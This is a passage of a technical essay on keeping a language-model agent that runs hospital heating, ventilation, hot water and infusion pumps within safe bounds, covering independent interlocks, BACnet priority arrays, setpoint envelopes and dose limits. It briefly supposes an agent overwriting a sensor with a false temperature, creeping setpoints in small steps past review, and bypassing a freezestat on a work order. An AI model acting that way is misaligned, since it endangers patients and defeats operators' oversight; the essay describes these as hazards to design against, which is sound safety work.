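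The lesson applies at least as strongly to a language-model agent, so an agent's good record is no reason to remove the freezestat. The Therac-25's program was small and fixed, but it still contained errors after the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. A language model is far harder to inspect, and its supplier may replace it every few months.

### What independence requires

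IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a plant's ordinary control system to be separate from and independent of the systems that protect against its failures, unless the control system is itself built as a safety system. Designers of an ordinary control system also may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. An agent that made one decision an hour and issued a dangerous command in one of every 10,000 decisions would have ten times that failure rate.

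Most building interlocks follow product standards instead, but the reasoning still holds. If dangerous commands occur at a rate λ and the interlock fails on a fraction q of them, then harm occurs at the rate

λ × q.

With one dangerous command a year and an interlock that fails 1% of the time, the coil would freeze about once a century if the two failures were unrelated. But if one dangerous command in ten comes from a fault that also disables the interlock, such as a shared temperature sensor that reads too high, then q, the chance that the interlock fails when a dangerous command arrives, rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The coil then freezes about once in nine years, and even a thermostat that never failed on its own would only extend this to about ten.

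The interlock therefore needs its own sensor. An agent that can take the supply-air sensor out of service and write a false temperature, as the previous section described, would defeat any protection that reads the same value. The freezestat avoids this problem because its tube has no property that the agent can overwrite.

The interlock's logic should also be separate. A contact in the fan's starter circuit has no program to change. But many fans now run from variable-speed drives, and the interlock may be wired to an input whose function depends on the drive's settings. If the agent can change those settings over the network, it can disable the interlock. In her 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

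An interlock should stop the equipment when its own power supply fails. A normally closed contact in the fan circuit does this, since a trip or a broken wire opens the circuit. Ryan describes an arrangement in which the safety switch instead closes a contact, energizing a relay that stops the fans. If the relay loses power, the switch can trip while the fans keep running, unless the circuit also detects that loss.

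The last requirement is that the interlock have a separate network path or none. Some safety systems use programmable controllers, and anyone who can reach the programming port may be able to alter the logic. IEC 61511, the process-industry counterpart of IEC 61508, restricts this connection, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis. Users may not leave the engineering interface plugged in while the plant runs, which surprises many who are used to general-purpose controllers. Processing Magazine's *When less is more* (2025) recommends hardware interlocks with no software or network connection, calling them immune to cyberattack. That claim is reasonable for the interlock itself, but an attacker or an agent could still cause harm that the interlock does not detect.

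For the controls themselves, the relevant standard is IEC 60730. According to IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2013), it covers building-automation controls and controls for equipment in hospitals. It divides control functions into three classes, which Microchip's *Software Classes* summarizes for software:

- Class A: the equipment's safety does not rely on the function. Renesas gives room thermostats and timers as examples.
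- Class B: the software prevents hazards when something other than the software fails. A thermal cutoff is an example.
- Class C: the software prevents hazards with no other protective device behind it. A typical example is a burner control that shuts off gas when the flame goes out.

An agent should have only class A functions. If removing the agent would make the building less safe, someone has given it a protective function that belongs to another device. A class B cutoff also needs care, because the definition of class B does not cover faults in the cutoff's own software.

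### The BACnet priority array

The 16 slots that settle conflicts between BACnet writers make up a property's priority array. Each slot holds either a value or Null, which means that there is no command at that level. ASHRAE (2025) reprints the rules in an official interpretation of the BACnet standard, ASHRAE 135. In symbols, the value in force is

present value = P[k], where k is the lowest-numbered slot with P[k] ≠ Null.

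A program relinquishes a command by writing Null at the same priority. If every slot is Null, the device uses a stored value called the relinquish default, as OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains. Clients cannot write to the array directly, so they change it by writing to the property with a priority attached.

NIST, the US standards institute, lists the levels with assigned uses:

| Level | Use |
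|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7, 9–16 | Available for the site to assign |

Level 6 protects motors and compressors from starting too often. After a change of state, the device can hold the new state at level 6 for a set time, which an agent could override by writing at level 5 but not at level 10.

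Suppose the agent writes to the hospital's outdoor-air damper at priority level 10, and the damper's relinquish default is 20% open. Smoke from a nearby fire then drifts toward the air intake, and the smoke-control program closes the damper with a write at level 2.

| Step | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 10 | Damper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | Null | Null | Null | 20% |
| Agent writes 60% | Null | Null | 60% | 60% |
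| Smoke control writes 0% | 0% | Null | 60% | 0% |
| Agent writes 80% | 0% | Null | 80% | 0% |
| Technician writes 30% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Smoke control relinquishes | Null | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Technician relinquishes | Null | Null | 80% | 80% |
| Agent relinquishes | Null | Null | Null | 20% |

The priority array keeps the damper closed during the smoke, even though the agent's write of 80% gets a success reply. That value stays in slot 10, so when the technician relinquishes the overriding command, perhaps hours later, the damper opens to 80% without any new command. If the outside air is below freezing by then, the coil depends on the freezestat for protection.

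The priority array ranks commands but does not check their values. If the array is empty, a command of 80% at level 16 takes effect just as a command of 20% would. An envelope has to set the permitted ranges.

The priority array also does not establish who is entitled to use a level, because the priority is only a number in the message. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes workstation software that limits users to certain levels, but an agent that writes directly to the controller may not pass through that software. If the agent can write at level 2, it can also cancel the smoke command by writing Null there. The gateway should therefore assign all the agent's writes one fixed priority, lower than the manual operator's level 8, and give the agent no parameter for changing it.

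Whether the priority order protects equipment also depends on how each site assigns the levels. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* notes that BACnet's names for the levels only suggest uses, and that implementers decide how to use them. If a contractor has put a protective sequence at level 12, an agent at level 10 will override it. When two programs write at the same level, the later command replaces the earlier one, so the agent needs a level of its own.

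A command in the priority array also does not expire. If the agent crashes after writing 80%, the value stays until someone overwrites or relinquishes it. The University of Calgary requires its building graphics to show the priority of each commandable point, which helps staff find leftover commands. A gateway can relinquish the agent's slot when the agent stops responding.

Non-commandable properties have no priority array, so an agent writing at level 16, the lowest priority, can still overwrite a technician's alarm limit. Writing Null may not undo the change. Under the rule that ASHRAE quotes, if a non-commandable property does not accept Null, the device reports success but leaves the value unchanged. ASHRAE agreed in 2025 that the rule should have applied only to properties that are commandable in some devices. An agent that tries to relinquish a setpoint should therefore read the value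 back to check whether it changed.

The array is software inside the controller, so it is not an independent interlock. If the damper must close in a fire, the fire-alarm system should be able to cut power to the damper's actuator through a relay and let a spring close it.

### Nuisance trips and bypasses

As maintenance staff often point out, interlocks sometimes trip when nothing is wrong, and people then bypass them. On some gas-heated units, the fan has to start before the burner, which may need a minute or more to clear leftover gas before it lights. On a cold day, the freezestat trips before any heat arrives, and the unit cannot restart. A technician can get it running by placing a short wire across the freezestat's contact, but this bypass may still be in place the next winter.

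Even a short bypass greatly increases the risk. If the freezestat that fails 1% of the time is also bypassed for 18 days a year, or 5% of the time, one dangerous command a year would freeze the coil about once in 17 years instead of once a century. Freezes would probably be even more frequent than that, because people bypass freezestats in cold weather.

A design standard quoted in *Freeze Protection Thermostat Logic* has a better arrangement for these units. It calls for a clearly marked button at the unit that bypasses the freezestat for at most 10 minutes. The operator has to be there to press it, and the protection returns automatically if the heat fails to start.

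Other trips have causes that staff can repair. Penn State's *Technical Bulletin* tells technicians to check that the freezestat's tube runs back and forth horizontally and that the outdoor-air damper closes tightly. A leaking damper endangers the coil, so a trip that looks like a nuisance may be correct.

A trip can also cause harm. Stopping an operating-room fan during surgery removes the clean airflow that protects the wound. ASHRAE's alternative is for the freezestat to close the outdoor-air damper and open the return damper, which can keep air moving while shutting out the cold air. Some equipment has no such safe state. Suspending an insulin pump prevents an overdose but becomes dangerous after several hours, so pumps need other protections.

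An agent that saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits may cause more nuisance trips, giving staff more reason to bypass the interlocks. The agent's permitted range should therefore stop well short of the trip point. The bypass should be a physical button that no BACnet point can operate. Otherwise, a work order such as "freezestat keeps tripping, please bypass" could lead the agent to switch off the coil's last protection.

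## Setpoint envelopes for building equipment

Interlocks act only when equipment is close to damage, so they would not stop an agent from leaving wards stuffy and operating rooms damp, or from letting bacteria grow in the hot water. To prevent this, engineers restrict the commands the agent can send. They first choose which kind of command to allow, then set an envelope of permitted values for it.

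### Three interfaces

The narrowest interface lets the agent choose only among controllers that engineers have already tested. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, tried this on a heat pump in a simulated house. Every five minutes, four trained controllers each proposed a power level. A language model received the proposals, an electricity price forecast, and a score for each proposal's immediate effect on comfort and cost, then chose which controller to follow. With GPT-4.1 choosing, the average daily score was 5.1% higher than with the best single controller. The study did not compare the language model with a simple rule that always takes the highest-scoring proposal, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

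In a second mode, the model gave weights to two controllers, and the heat pump ran at the weighted average. If the model returned two invalid answers in a row, the best single controller took over. With one of the smaller models, this happened in up to 9.3% of steps.

Every controller on this interface's list must be safe in every state in which the agent can select it. The gateway should also limit how often the agent switches controllers, since rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. Averaged commands need a separate check because some can't be carried out. For example, averaging a command to run one chiller with a command to run two gives 1.5 chillers.

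A wider interface lets the agent choose a setpoint within a range. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave a program 12 such commands for a chiller plant. The program, which was not a language model, learned from the plant's measurements which settings used the least energy. For example, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C) and run one to three cooling towers, while local controllers did the rest. Even with four values for each continuous command, the ranges allowed about 10 million combinations. Further limits reduced these to about 100,000.

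The widest interface lets the agent drive actuators directly. In *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested fan-speed control in a simulated seven-zone office. When a language model worked alone, the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants was about 16% at best. It fell to 7.3% when a language model only proposed a set of permitted speeds and a reinforcement-learning program chose among them. However, the permitted set is not a hard limit, because a language model generates it. That model had learned from past operation, so its limits reflect what operators usually did. An engineer would still need to set a fixed envelope around them.

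| Interface | Example command | What engineers have to check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a controller | "Run the night program" | Every controller on the list, and switching between them | The wrong program for the conditions |
| Set a reference | Supply air at 15 °C | The range and the local controller | The local controller accurately holds a poor value |
| Drive an actuator | Valve 40% open | The plant's response at every position | Nothing corrects the valve until the agent's next decision |

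It makes sense for the hospital's agent to choose setpoints for the supply air and chilled water, and to select from a few tested control programs for surgery, cleaning and standby in the operating rooms. An agent that decides once an hour has no good reason to control a valve directly.

### Building the envelope

ASHRAE's Guideline 36, a collection of control programs for air handlers and central plant, already contains many of the numbers needed for an envelope. The guideline is voluntary, and its values are defaults for fixed programs, so an engineer should treat them as starting points. The table shows an illustrative envelope for the hospital's chilled-water setpoint and the chillers behind it.

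| Limit | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Absolute range | 5 to 7.5 °C |
| Rate of change | Up by 0.5 °C or down by 1 °C in any 15 minutes |
| Minimum on and off times | 15 minutes for each combination of chillers, unless a machine fails |
| Linked limit | Chilled water far enough below the cooling-tower water |
| Time near the edge | At most 2 degree-hours a day above 7 °C |
| Expiry | 90 minutes, then back to the ordinary program |

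The most demanding room determines the absolute range. ASHRAE (2021) gives 60 °F (15.6 °C) as a typical maximum for chilled water but advises a lower maximum where the coils would not perform adequately at that temperature. The hospital needs a much lower maximum because even 12 °C water leaves its operating rooms damp on a humid afternoon. ASHRAE's ventilation standard for health care, Standard 170, requires operating rooms to stay between 20 and 24 °C, according to ASHRAE's *Conditioning for the environment of critical care hospital operating rooms*. Price Industries' *An Overview of Air Distribution and Filtration Requirements* also lists requirements for at least 20 air changes an hour, four of them with outdoor air, and a pressure at least 0.01 inches of water (2.5 Pa) above the surroundings, so that air leaks out of the room rather than in. An engineer uses these requirements to calculate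 the highest chilled-water temperature that meets them on the most humid day the plant has to handle.

For ordinary rooms, the lower limit on outdoor air comes from ASHRAE Standard 62.1, and ASHRAE advises against supplying less even at the minimum setting. The standard calculates the requirement as

V = R_p · P + R_a · A,

where P is the number of people and A is the floor area. For offices, R_p is 2.5 liters per second per person and R_a is 0.3 per square meter. An office of 200 m² with 20 people needs 110 liters per second, and with five people about 73. If the gateway cannot count people, it should enforce the figure for a full room.

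A fixed range wastes some energy because the chilled water could safely be warmer on dry days. The upper limit could instead rise when the air is dry and fall when it is humid. ASHRAE (2024) added three control strategies to Guideline 36 that adjust the supply-air temperature to limit room humidity. The drawback of a variable upper limit is that it depends on a humidity sensor.

Limits on the rate of change should be tighter in the direction that saves energy. The guideline's "trim and respond" logic works this way for the air pressure in a supply duct. In ASHRAE's (2019) example, the program lowers the pressure setpoint by 10 Pa every two minutes while no more than two rooms need more air. Above that number, it raises the setpoint by 15 Pa for each further request, up to 37 Pa at once. If the plant cannot reach a setpoint, the agent should not move it further in the same direction. The control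 logic in ASHRAE's *Addendum r to Guideline 36-2021* (2024) lowers the cooling-tower water setpoint by 1 °F per interval and moves it back up if the towers cannot reach it.

ASHRAE's chilled-water program sets a minimum on time of 15 minutes for each combination of chillers. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, a chiller could switch at most once every two hours. One could be switched off only if the others could carry the load for two hours, and the researchers used fixed rules to decide this. A timer also needs an exception for faults, and ASHRAE's program allows an immediate change if a required machine is unavailable. Delays can also be too long. With 15 minutes between fan starts, a large bank of fans could take hours to reach the required number, so ASHRAE (2026) cut the default delay to five minutes, which tests in several buildings had found stable.

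Some commands are safe alone and harmful together. Suppose an operating room of 150 m³ receives 3,600 m³ of air an hour and loses 3,200 through its exhaust. The agent cuts the supply to 3,100, which still gives more than 20 air changes. But the exhaust now removes more than the supply delivers, so unfiltered corridor air flows in. The gateway therefore has to check supply and exhaust as a pair. Chillers need a similar check on their lift, the difference between the cooling-tower water leaving the chiller and the chilled water it supplies:

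T_tower − T_chilled ≥ L_min.

If the manufacturer requires a lift of at least 12 °C and the tower water leaves at 18 °C, chilled water at 5 °C is acceptable but chilled water at 7.5 °C is not, even though both are within the absolute range.

Linked limits can also contradict each other. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements, and at times no command satisfied them all. Control then returned to the building's ordinary program. In other cases, the limits forbade settings that the ordinary program used routinely. The building managers had never had to state their limits so exactly. An engineer can find many such conflicts in advance by testing the limits against a year of recorded conditions to check that they always allow at least one command.

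A value may be tolerable for an hour but not for a week. ASHRAE's program has a rule of this kind for plants that can cool water with the towers alone. It starts a chiller if the water is 2 °F too warm for 20 minutes or 4 °F too warm for 10. Both come to 40 degree-minutes, so a larger excess gets less time. For an agent, the gateway can add up the excess over a day:

Σ max(0, x − x_c) · Δt ≤ B,

where x is the setpoint, x_c is a caution level inside the permitted range, Δt is the time between checks and B is the daily allowance. With a caution level of 7 °C and an allowance of 2 degree-hours, the agent can hold 7.5 °C for four hours a day.

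Finally, each command should expire, since BACnet keeps a value in force even after the agent that wrote it has crashed. For an agent that decides hourly, a 90-minute limit allows for one late reply. The gateway should renew a command only after a new decision based on fresh readings, because a script that resends the last value every hour would defeat the purpose. Missing readings also need a safe default. When the guideline's fan program loses contact with a room's air terminal, it treats the terminal as needing its maximum airflow. This wastes some fan power but avoids leaving the room short of air.

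### Hot water needs more than one range

An agent that saves energy has good reasons to store hot water at a lower temperature. A tank at 50 °C in a 20 °C room loses a quarter less heat than one at 60 °C. Heat pumps also run more efficiently at 50 °C, according to *The heat is on hot water part 2* from CIBSE, the British institution for building-services engineers.

The danger is Legionella, bacteria that cause a potentially fatal pneumonia when people inhale droplets from showers and taps. HSE's *Managing legionella in hot and cold water systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, explains that the bacteria multiply between 20 and 45 °C and do not survive above 60 °C. Water stored at 50 °C is too hot for growth, but it cools toward the growth range in the pipes. Yet hot water also scalds. CIBSE puts the risk at 45 °C and above, and building regulations limit bath water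 to 48 °C. A single range for "hot-water temperature" would have to be at least 60 °C and at most 48 °C. The limits belong to different places in the system:

| Place | Limit | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | At least 60 °C | Setpoint, from 63 to 66 °C |
| Hot supply at the outlets | At least 55 °C within a minute | Nothing |
| Bath tap | At most 48 °C | Nothing, a mixing valve sets it |
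| Cold water | Below 20 °C | Nothing |

The 55 °C figure is for health-care buildings, and HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* gives 50 °C for others. The mixing valve, which blends hot and cold water, has to be close to the tap because the blended water is warm enough for Legionella to grow in any pipe beyond the valve.

The agent's lowest tank setpoint is 63 °C rather than 60 °C because the water can be up to 3 °C colder than the setpoint. The example assumes a sensor accurate to 1 °C and a thermostat that lets the water cool by 2 °C before reheating. The effect of a limit also depends on which sensor it uses. Luo and colleagues capped the water in a plant's main supply pipe at 45 °F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so their program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, and the pipe sensor then read 45 °F. If the pipe sensor had been the faulty one,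 the water would have been too warm without breaking any limit.

An agent can also cause Legionella growth without changing the tank temperature. If it switches off the circulation pump at night to save power, the water in the pipes cools through the growth range while the tank stays at 63 °C. The agent should therefore have no control over the pump. An envelope also doesn't ensure that necessary work gets done. Someone still has to flush little-used outlets weekly and check temperatures monthly at the outlets nearest to and farthest from each tank, as HSE asks.

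### How small steps add up

A limit on each step does not limit the total. If each change can be at most r, then after n steps

|x_n − x_0| ≤ n · r,

which grows without end. ASHRAE's duct-pressure program starts at 120 Pa and would reach zero in 24 minutes if it lowered the setpoint by 10 Pa every two minutes. A fixed minimum and the rooms' requests prevent this.

Suppose the only rule for the hospital's hot-water tank is that a new setpoint must be within 0.5 °C of the present one. An agent that lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C a day can take it from 63 to 50 °C in 26 days, and a technician who reviews any one of these changes sees a minor adjustment. To prevent this, the gateway should use its own log to measure every request from a fixed reference that the engineer chose. The absolute range does this for a single point. A daily cap on total movement, counting both directions, also stops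 an agent from wearing out valves by moving a setpoint up and down.

Drift can also spread across many points. If the agent lowers the cooling setpoint by 1 °C in 100 rooms within an hour, each change may be acceptable, but the combined load could exceed the chillers' capacity, and the operating rooms would warm up. A cap on the number of rooms whose setpoints can change at once would prevent this.

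Envelopes can widen over time. An agent that saves energy will often keep a setpoint at its limit, and staff who have had no complaints may relax the limit by half a degree, and later by another half. Each review should base the limit on the harm it prevents, not on the last value that caused no trouble.

### Clip, reject or escalate

When a command falls outside the envelope, the gateway can clip it to the nearest permitted value, reject it, or escalate it to a person.

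Clipping keeps the plant running and suits small overshoots. If the agent sets supply air to 16.3 °C and the ceiling is 16 °C, the difference hardly matters. But clipping can turn a nonsensical command into a valid and wrong one. Suppose the intended setpoint is 55 °F (12.8 °C) and the agent sends 55 to a point that works in Celsius. The gateway clips this to 16 °C, the warmest permitted setting, although the intended one was nearly the coldest. Clipping linked commands one at a time can also produce a pair that breaks the linked limit.

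Rejection is better when a value is far outside the range, has the wrong units or violates linked limits. However, it leaves the previous command in force, which may no longer be safe. For example, if the weather has turned humid and the agent sends a malformed request for colder water, rejecting the request keeps the warm setpoint. A rejected command should therefore not extend the previous command's expiry time.

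The gateway should escalate to a person when neither the old setpoint nor the nearest permitted one is clearly safe, or when the agent keeps sending commands that the gateway rejects. Escalation works only if someone can respond before harm occurs, so the gateway also needs a default for when nobody answers.

The gateway must always tell the agent which value it applied. Suppose a ward is too warm and the agent requests supply air at 10 °C. The gateway clips this to 12 °C but replies only "success". An hour later the ward is still warm, and the agent concludes that even 10 °C air is not enough. It may then start another chiller or report a fault that does not exist. Learning programs have the same problem if they record the value they requested instead of the one applied, because they then attribute the result to the wrong value. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the building's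 own system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

Proportional-integral controllers have a version of this fault called windup. When a valve is fully open, the integral term keeps growing as if the valve could open further, so the controller reacts late when the error reverses. The usual fix is to feed the valve's actual position back into the calculation. The reply to an agent's request should likewise contain the requested value, the applied value, the limit that caused any difference, and the expiry time. These replies disclose the limits, and the agent may then operate right at them, so the limits need to include a margin.

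### Google's cooling system and its successors

The best-known example of such an envelope predates language-model agents. In 2016, Google and its laboratory DeepMind built a system of neural networks that recommended cooling settings for data centers. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system then began to apply the settings itself every five minutes.

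Google lists eight safeguards for its automated cooling system. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. The cloud software and the plant stayed in constant communication, and the system was continuously monitored for violations. A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Ordinary control rules served as a backup, and operators could override the system at any time. Google also deliberately narrowed the operating range, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures come from the company and are measured against past performance, not a control group.

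Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, made a fairer comparison at a university and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, their program and Trane's ordinary one controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and load, and left out the two hours after each handover. Their program used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It always stayed within the limits on commands. Measured temperatures and flows also depend on weather and demand, and it broke the limits on those about as often as the ordinary program did. If it broke one of those limits by too much, the ordinary program took over, and Trane had to switch the new program back on by hand.

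Nearly all of these safeguards would work with a language-model agent, because they do not depend on how the program chooses its actions. The confidence check is the exception. Luo and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much ten neural networks disagreed when predicting energy use and limit violations, and a language model's statement that it is confident is no substitute for that measurement.

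Wide adoption has been slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to the one used there. Other trials in real buildings include one from 2025, cited by Zhong and colleagues, in which a reinforcement-learning controller cut energy use by about 40%, with up to 43% fewer temperature violations than rule-based control.

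## Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals have set limits on drug doses for more than 20 years. An infusion pump delivers a drug through a tube, usually into a vein, at a rate that a nurse programs. *"Smart Pump" Technology Reduces Errors* (Reves, 2003) describes general-purpose pumps whose highest rate was 10,000 times their lowest, because the same pump might serve a 200 kg adult and then a 600 g premature baby. In one fatal case, someone entered morphine as 90 mg an hour instead of 9.0. Manufacturers then added software that checks each dose against limits chosen by the hospital. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) reports that 89.5% of US hospitals used such pumps by 2018. The pumps' logs contain millions of cases in which a program restricted a person's commands.

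### Protections built into the pump

An infusion pump's primary function is to deliver the programmed dose accurately. The international standard for this, IEC 60601-2-24 (IEC, 2012), covers pumps for drugs and for liquid food. *Differences Between IEC 60601-2-24 Edition 1.0 and 2.0* (Lam) summarizes the clauses on which this table is based.

| Fault | Possible harm | What the standard requires |
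|---|---|---|
| Free flow: the drug runs in without the pump's control | Overdose within minutes | A syringe pump must not start if the syringe is badly seated, and must alarm if someone removes it during delivery |
| Air in the line | A bubble blocks a blood vessel | An alarm before the air can reach the vein, and no restart by a single action |
| Occlusion: a blocked tube | Missed drug, then a sudden dose when the tube clears | An alarm and a stop at a set pressure |
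| Any single fault that causes over-delivery | Overdose | An alarm, and a stop or a trickle that only keeps the vein open |

Protective parts can also fail unnoticed, so the standard requires faults in several of them to become obvious to the operator by the time the tubing is due for replacement. The air rule exempts portable pumps that deliver under the skin, such as the insulin pump in the earlier examples, where a bubble displaces insulin but does not enter a vein.

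Occlusion alarms can be slow because pressure builds only as the motor pushes fluid into the blocked line. Suppose the tubing stretches to hold an extra 0.5 mL before the alarm sounds. At 5 mL an hour the alarm takes six minutes, and at 1 mL an hour it takes 30. Until then, the pump reports normal delivery while the patient receives nothing. An agent that saw the patient's blood pressure falling might raise the rate, and when the tube cleared, the patient would get the stored 0.5 mL and then the drug at the higher rate. If a patient does not respond to an increase, a nurse should check the line before the gateway permits another.

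In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the pump adequately addresses its hazards. For a networked pump, the safety case should cover how the connection could cause a wrong dose. It should also cover harm from the pump's own protections. The guidance lists nearly the same four cases as STPA: a protective action may be missing, unsafe, mistimed, or of the wrong duration. For example, if a pump stops delivering noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, because of a small bubble, it can endanger a patient in shock within minutes.

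None of these protections would have prevented the morphine overdose, because the pump accurately delivered the dose that someone had entered.

### The drug library

Dose error reduction software checks each dose against a drug library. A hospital's pharmacists build the library, which lists each drug's standard concentrations, dosing units and dose limits. They divide it into care areas so that a drug can have different limits in adult intensive care and the newborn unit. The nurse selects the care area, the drug and the concentration, then enters the dose and, for some drugs, the patient's weight. The software calculates the flow rate and compares the dose with the limits for that care area.

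A nurse who exceeds a soft limit gets a warning but can confirm the dose anyway. Some pumps also give a step-change alert when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage, and the nurse can confirm past that too. A nurse cannot confirm a dose past a hard limit. However, *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the US hospital accreditor The Joint Commission, describes how a nurse can bypass the limit by programming the infusion in basic mode, outside the drug library. The pump then has a flow rate but no drug name, so it cannot apply any limit for that drug.

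Limits also go out of date. Alamer and Alanazi cite a study of 49 hospitals in 12 health systems, 11 of which had substantial delays of 22 to 192 days in library updates. A gateway that relies on the pump's limits should therefore check which library version the pump is running.

### A unit error and a fivefold error

Suppose a physician orders noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min) for a 70 kg patient. The patient should receive

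0.1 × 70 = 7 mcg/min.

If the nurse or an agent enters 7 in the per-kilogram field, the pump calculates

7 × 70 = 490 mcg/min,

which is 70 times the ordered dose. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, studied a hospital in Bogotá whose hard limit for noradrenaline was 0.8 mcg/kg/min. That limit blocks an entry of 7. It would not block 0.5, which is five times the order. In general, a hard limit H stops an overdose by a factor k only if

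k · d > H,

where d is the correct dose. With an order of 0.1, errors of up to eight times pass. With an order of 0.05, errors of up to 16 times pass, including a misplaced decimal point.

This unit error multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. Reves describes a real case in which someone programmed nitroglycerin per kilogram by mistake and the patient received 60 times the intended dose. In a 3 kg newborn, the same mistake only triples the dose, which may well be within the limits. The reverse mistake, entering 0.1 in a field for mcg/min, gives the 70 kg patient one-seventieth of the intended dose, so the library needs minimum dose limits as well.

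Dose limits cannot detect a wrong concentration. The pump calculates the flow rate in mL per hour as

rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration.

For the order above and a bag containing 16 mcg/mL, the pump runs at about 26 mL an hour. If the bag actually contains 64 mcg/mL, the patient receives 0.4 mcg/kg/min while the pump displays 0.1. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to stock few concentrations and to consider hard limits on low custom concentrations, because the pump runs too fast when the concentration entered is too low.

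In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals often set wide dose ranges to reduce alarms. They warn that this allows overtreatment within the range, and that doses of insulin, heparin or opioids at the extremes could severely harm some patients. They propose separate ranges for groups of patients with unusual needs and narrower ranges for everyone else.

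Limiting each dose does not limit the total, just as small setpoint changes can add up to a large one. An insulin pump with a limit of 10 units per bolus would accept the second 2.8-unit bolus in the earlier overdose example. Pumps for patient-controlled pain relief address this by enforcing a minimum time between doses and capping the total over several hours.

### How staff respond to alerts

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest recent set of pump logs, recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020, all from one type of pump. The researchers work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues studied five adult intensive-care units at one hospital in 2023, the first year the hospital monitored its drug library.

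| | Souza and colleagues | Narváez-Martínez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infusions | 13.7 million | 35,738 |
| Share programmed through the library | 96% | 66% |
| Hard-limit alerts per 100 library infusions | 2.5 | 24 |
| Overrides per 100 library infusions | 28 | 42 |

In Bogotá, a third of infusions had no drug-specific limit. Where limits did apply, they stopped some extreme entries. The highest blocked attempt for midazolam, a sedative, was 200 mg an hour against a limit of 15. For noradrenaline, blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280 mcg/kg/min. The hospital's count of blocks includes both the 280 entry, which was 350 times the limit and must have been a mistake, and the 0.9 entry, which could have been a deliberate dose for a patient in severe shock.

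Across the 90 institutions, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of step-change alerts. Many of these overrides were probably reasonable, since a nurse who is raising noradrenaline for a deteriorating patient will trigger step-change alerts repeatedly. But the few alerts that matter look like the rest. Souza and colleagues also counted about three "good catches" per 100 library infusions, meaning alerts that led someone to reprogram the pump. Two-thirds of these were hard-limit alerts, which they counted automatically as good catches, even though a nurse could have then entered the same dose in basic mode.

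Staff seem to pay more attention when alerts are rare. Reves reports early logs from 135 pumps, in which alerts appeared on 1.7% of infusion starts and staff changed the programming after 23% of the alerts. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports alerts on 4.4% of starts, and staff canceled or reprogrammed after 26% of them. Souza and colleagues report 33 alerts per 100 infusions, and staff heeded fewer than 4% of those they could override. The three sets of pumps had different alerts and patients, so this comparison does not prove that frequent alerts caused the overrides. The causes of hazards listed in FDA's guidance nevertheless include warnings so frequent that users ignore them.

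Institutions that programmed at least 95% of infusions through the drug library had about the same alert and override rates as the others. But changing a badly chosen limit can reduce overrides. Alamer and Alanazi describe a hospital that raised its soft limit for heparin from 1,500 to 1,800 units an hour, which removed about 55% of the related overrides.

### Whether the software prevents errors

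The evidence that smart pumps reduce total medication errors is weaker than the evidence that they block individual overdoses. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) compared periods with the software's alerts and limits on and off, across 744 admissions for heart surgery. The rate of serious medication errors was 2.03 per 100 patient-pump-days with the software off and 2.41 with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff bypassed the drug library 571 times, or 25% of the time, which the researchers thought partly explained the result. There were 25 preventable injuries, 14 with the software off and 11 with it on, too few to detect a moderate benefit.

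Studies without a randomized comparison are more favorable to the software. Alamer and Alanazi cite an Australian hospital where errors fell by almost 80% when staff used the software but did not fall significantly when they did not use it. They also cite a two-year study in an adult intensive-care unit, where the pumps intercepted 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. Such counts do not show how many patients the software saved from harm, because a nurse might have noticed some of the errors anyway.

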